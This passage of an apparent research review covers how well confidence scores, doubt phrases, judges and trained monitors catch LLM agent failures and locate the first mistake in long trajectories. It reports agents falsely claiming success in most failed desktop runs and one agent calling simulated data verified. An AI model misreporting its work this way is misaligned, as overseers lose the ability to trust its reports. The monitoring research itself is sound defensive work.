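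ALFWorld includes a planner that computes the remaining actions needed to reach the goal, so Lin and colleagues could also judge individual steps. A step counts as wrong if it makes this plan longer. At the first wrong step of a run, mean confidence in the action was 0.856 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.844 for Llama. Given these means, a trigger that fires when confidence is below 0.7 would miss at least 52% of Qwen's first mistakes and at least 48% of Llama's. Llama's mean confidence over all steps was roughly 0.83 to 0.85, so its confidence gave almost no warning of the first mistake.

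The planner's labels also show how far outcome labels can differ from labels for individual steps. From the published success rates, about 27% of Qwen's failing runs and 16% of Llama's contained no wrong step under this rule. (The rule is lenient, since wandering around without getting further from the goal doesn't count as a mistake.)

Wrong steps also tend to occur in the same runs. If errors were independent, 49% of Qwen's runs would get through the first 20 steps without one, but 62% did. The runs with errors therefore have a large influence on any miss rate calculated per step. After a first mistake, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the agents using up their 50 steps undoing the damage.

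### Does catching more failures improve results?

A low miss rate helps only if the check repairs more runs than it spoils. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express this as:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention makes succeed, and d the share of successful runs that it makes fail. The intervention raises the success rate if p is greater than d / (r + d).

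In a pilot on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, it helps only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. About 89% did, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If only 50% of runs failed without intervention, the same r and d would give a predicted loss of 22 points.

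Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, and GLM-4.7's by 0 to 4 points. On the full set of ALFWorld tasks, where Qwen3-8B succeeded 5.8% of the time, adding warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 points.

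Vasudev and colleagues tried six intervention thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, and all of them gave a lower success rate than no intervention. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success rates would have risen by just 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

The miss rate affects both sides of the formula, because a trigger that catches more failures usually interrupts more successful runs too. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80, 30% of runs fail, and an intervention rescues 20% of the failing runs it interrupts but ruins 20% of the successful ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, a trigger that flags 10% of successful runs misses 54% of failures and raises the success rate by 1.4 points. One that flags 30% of successful runs misses 25% of failures but raises the success rate by only 0.3 points.

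Li and colleagues took 1,864 runs from AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, intervened at every step but the last, one step at a time, and let the agent continue to the end each time. This produced about 82,000 alternative runs. The interventions were self-reflection, feedback from a critic, an action from a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average task score (1 for success, 0 for failure) by up to 0.14 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.32 for Qwen3.6-35B.

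Intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's success rate on AppWorld by 9.9 points from a baseline of 65.5%. On ALFWorld, where the baseline was only 52.5%, it raised the success rate to 69.0%.

Uncertainty scores identified failing AppWorld runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but were poor at finding the step where help would make a difference. Within a failed run, the typical rank correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of advice was only 0.15, even for the best of 14 scores. Interventions helped less at steps a judge marked as wrong than at steps marked as right. In runs that could still be rescued, the first marked error was usually in the last third, while the most helpful place to intervene was around the middle.

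Li and colleagues' own method, VoS, uses the measured outcomes to learn where an intervention is likely to help. It also sets its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it interrupts, with a target between 5% and 30%. VoS improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Removing the limit made the gain smaller in nine of them.

These losses come from interventions that change what the agent does next. A reviewer who approves correct actions unchanged would have a d close to zero. Catching more failures would then improve results at any failure rate, as long as the reviewer can fix some of them. Reviewing the correct steps would still take time.

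## Long trajectories with the first mistake marked by people

In ALFWorld, a planner that knows where everything is in the simulated house supplied the step labels. Real software projects have no such planner, so people have to read the log and decide where a run went wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, did this for 2,518 runs: 1,851 command-line tasks from TerminalBench (33 steps on average), 565 repairs to software projects from SWE-bench (28 steps), and 102 analyses of biological data from BixBench (10 steps). The longest run has 200 steps.

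### What counts as the first mistake

Under their rule, a step is wrong if it commits the agent to something instead of only reading from the environment, if it was a bad choice given what the agent knew then, and if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. In at least the science runs, the annotators also saw a language model's suggestions, so they may have been less independent than one would infer from these figures.

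Excluding read-only steps can change a miss rate completely. In the booking log, the search for Sunday flights only reads data, so it doesn't count as a mistake if the exclusion is applied strictly. The first mistake is then either the choice of a Sunday flight in step 4 or the rebooking in step 5. A trigger with a threshold of 0.85 fires at both, so its miss rate for first mistakes drops from 100% to 0%, even though the agent and the scores are the same.

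First mistakes are rare even among wrong steps. Rahman and colleagues released 74,739 labeled steps from software and terminal runs. About 9.4% of these steps are wrong, but only 1.5% are first mistakes, because errors come in streaks. In terminal runs, 5.3% of the steps that follow a correct step are wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that follow a wrong one. A trigger that missed all 1,088 first mistakes but caught the other 5,906 wrong steps would therefore miss only 16% of wrong steps.

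The annotators found no single turning point in 588 of the failed runs (about 43%). Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. Even a trigger that fired on every first mistake would have no marked mistake to catch in these runs. In another 343 runs, the agent made a first mistake but solved the task anyway.

In a separate audit, a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files. The step labels mark 54% of these as correct, so letting them through would not raise a trigger's miss rate.

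### Mistakes that the agent never mentions

Rahman and colleagues had language models read the agent's later reasoning and judge whether it ever acknowledged its first mistake. Among runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one in 38.5%. It caught the mistake without any signal from the environment in about one run in seven. In the remaining runs, nearly half of the total, it noticed only after a signal such as an error message.

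A trigger uses the agent's confidence score at the time of the action, while judgments about whether the agent noticed its mistake depend on what it wrote afterward. Suppose the flight agent searches for Sunday with a confidence of 0.90 and realizes its error when it reads the new itinerary. That counts as noticing, although the trigger didn't fire. If another agent gives the same search a confidence of 0.60 and never mentions the problem again, the trigger fires, but the agent is judged not to have noticed.

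The miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than 38.5%. The figures are only indirect evidence about that rate. If agents seldom find their mistakes unaided, they may have had little doubt when they made them.

Noticing also differs a lot between domains. In software runs, the agent's reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Yet the software agents were far more likely to solve the task:

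| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a first mistake that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| The same, if the agent noticed the mistake | 76% | 18% |
| The same, if it didn't | 76% | 16% |
| Failed runs with no marked mistake | 50% | 43% |
| Failed runs whose last step is correct | 71% | 88% |
| The same, without runs that have no marked mistake (derived) | 41% | 78% |

(The two figures of 76% can't average to 72%, so that comparison probably leaves out some runs, perhaps those whose logs contain no reasoning.)

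Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal tasks to feedback. In a software project, tests can expose an error that the agent overlooked and confirm its repair. Terminal tasks provide less feedback, so an agent may know that something is wrong without finding a fix. Science agents did badly at both noticing errors and recovering from them, but there were few such runs. They describe their findings on noticing, recovery and domain differences as directional because the samples are smaller.

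Across software and terminal runs, 84.1% of the failures ended on a step that was correct by itself (a figure caption gives 83.5%). This includes failed runs with no marked mistake, which end on a correct step by definition. Without them, the share is 78% for terminal runs and 41% for software runs (last row of the table). When a failed run ends on a correct step, even a score that perfectly tracked the correctness of each step would be high at the end, so a trigger that checked only the last step would miss the failure.

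### Absent doubt and ignored doubt

An agent may return the same wrong result whether it had no doubts or ignored them. A confidence trigger could help only if the agent had doubts and the confidence score reflects them.

There is evidence that many failing agents express doubt. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and it failed 71. They searched its reasoning for 16 patterns, chosen in advance, matching phrases such as "not working" and "different approach". At least one appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of the 290 successful ones (45%).

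A trigger that fired on any such phrase would miss 12 of the 71 failures, or 17% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 27%). It would flag 53% of all runs, and checking the same number of runs at random would miss 47% of failures. Part of this advantage comes from length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long and so had more chances to contain a phrase. But failed runs averaged 25.6 phrases and successful runs 3.5, which is still about three times as many after adjusting for length. The rate of these phrases distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.76. Under the bell-curve assumption, a trigger based on this rate that flags 10% of successful runs would miss 61% of failures.

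Hardly any of this doubt appeared in the agent's final reports. The agent claimed success in 64 of the 71 failed runs, so at least 52 of them contained both a phrase of doubt and a claim of success. In one run the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that the task was done. An operator who accepted every run with a success claim would miss 90% of failures, while one who accepted the same number of runs at random would miss 92%. Coding agents' stated success estimates were also little better than chance.

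Kumar and colleagues found that confidence measured from token probabilities did not predict failure on these tasks, so a trigger based on it would have been of little use, even where the agent wrote that it was stuck.

Their own monitor combines phrases of doubt with signals such as output length and unexpected changes on the screen. They set its threshold so that, with 95% confidence, it would raise a false alarm on at most 10% of successful runs. It missed 57.7% of failures, while random alarms on the same number of runs would have missed about 86%. When it caught a failure, it typically did so 31 steps before the end. When they allowed false alarms on up to 20% of successful runs, it missed 44% of failures, compared with 62% for a trigger based on output length alone. Nobody marked the first mistake in these runs, so it isn't clear whether the alarms came before or after it.

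Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed multi-agent runs, annotated by a language model rather than a person. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. In another 14, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for verification, and nobody acted on it. The other 52 runs (55%) contained neither sign.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the agent's error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it and carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41, although it was in their input. One agent noted that the distances for some gyms were simulated but still reported those gyms as verified.

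The 55% without any sign of doubt is much higher than the 17% of failed desktop runs without a phrase of doubt, but the measures differ. The desktop study counts even one "different approach" as doubt, though the phrase may only mean that the agent changed its plan. The desktop runs were also often longer than the multi-agent ones. Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures can't show how many successful runs a trigger based on voiced doubt would interrupt.

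Agents acted on their doubt in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but this never fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

### Tool results that are wrong but look right

Whether an agent expresses doubt depends a lot on what its tools return. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with six models by inserting one fault per run into 24 multi-turn tasks from the function-calling leaderboard. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. A language model then judged whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem, and its verdicts matched one author's on 86% of 92 trials.

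| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88–94% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 46–71% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 18–37% |

Agents let 41% of the wrong values pass. The share they failed to recognize may be higher, because they also complained about 26.8% of correct results. If they would have complained about that same share of wrong values without recognizing the error, they recognized only 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors.

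The tools caused these faults, not the agents, and Kraishan did not measure confidence, so this too is indirect evidence about the miss rate. But an agent's own mistake can produce the same situation. For example, a search for the wrong day can return a valid list of flights.

Prompting the agent to check every result against its expectations didn't improve its recognition of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%, though Kraishan tried this with only one model family. Models with extended reasoning treated faults as problems 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often.

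Noticing the fault didn't clearly improve recovery here either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed it and 55.7% of those where they didn't. Among trials with the same model and kind of fault, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the fault, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Is the least confident step the first mistake?

Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs, allows a more direct test. People marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest step that introduced the mistake responsible for the failure. If a system checks only the least confident step of each run, its miss rate is the share of runs in which that step isn't the marked one.

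Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, report the necessary figures for several scores, including perplexity, which is high when the average token probability is low. They computed perplexity with Qwen3.5-9B, but the agents that made the mistakes ran on GPT-4o, so the score measures Qwen's uncertainty rather than the agents' own.

| Steps checked in each run | Miss rate, short runs (derived) | Miss rate, long runs (derived) |
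|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 96% | 92% |
| One at random | 88% | 95% |
| Longest | 81% | 80% |
| Highest hidden-state score | 61% | 67% |
| Highest SOAP score | 52% | 66% |
| Five highest SOAP scores | 9% | 49% |

The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52. In the short runs, checking the step with the highest perplexity is worse than checking one at random. In the long runs it looks slightly better, but each test set of long runs has only 29 runs, so the difference could be noise.

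The result is probably poor partly because a wrong step can read naturally, while the error messages and retries that follow it look unusual. Averaging over tokens may also favor short messages, and the shortest step is almost never the marked error. The longest step is a better guess than the one with the highest perplexity.

The hidden-state score does better. It measures how far a step's hidden states depart from patterns common in other failed runs, where most steps are sound. SOAP, the full method, also raises an earlier step's score if suspicious later steps draw on it. Because it needs those later steps, SOAP can help an operator find a mistake afterward but can't stop it. Five steps are also a large share of a short run, so checking five at random would miss the first mistake in only about 40% of the short runs, compared with about 75% of the long ones.

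Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, tested another score on Who&When, which they call progress advantage. For each token, it is proportional to:

log(probability after reinforcement learning / probability before it)

Progress advantage gives a step a low score if training made its tokens less likely, and the lowest-scored step is the predicted error. Because the score divides by the probability those tokens had before training, text such as a correct tool call isn't penalized just for being unusual. Progress advantage located the marked error more accurately than Self-Certainty, a score that measures how concentrated the trained model's token probabilities are. On the long runs, it came close to AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for this task. The comparison may favor progress advantage, because the researchers chose the best way of combining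 token scores for each application.

Both tests depend on uncertain labels. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to find the origin of the error in 88 of these runs, without showing it the human labels, it chose the step people had marked in only 40. A trigger that fired on exactly the marked step in every run would therefore miss 55% of the origins the model chose. In 26 of the benchmark's 58 long runs, a content filter had blocked the agent that coordinated the others, and in 25 of those the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

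None of these tests measured the stated confidence of the agent that made the mistake. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, where flagging steps with confidence below 0.7 would miss at least about half of the first mistakes, but the planner rather than people labeled those mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues tried the alternative of giving a finished run to a strong model and asking it to find the first mistake. The judge can also answer that there is none, so it works as a trigger for the whole run:

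| Judge and task | Faulty runs missed | Chance (derived) | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 18% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 68% | 76% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal | 2% | 7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal | 8% | 18% | 25% |

GPT-5.5 misses few faulty runs because it flags most runs, including many sound ones. Even with the whole log, neither judge finds the exact step in more than a third of the faulty runs. Allowing an error of up to three steps raises GPT-5.5's accuracy on software runs to 49%.

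Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on the human labels, which made it better at locating first mistakes than the much larger judges. Using Scout to choose among several finished attempts at each task raised the success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.
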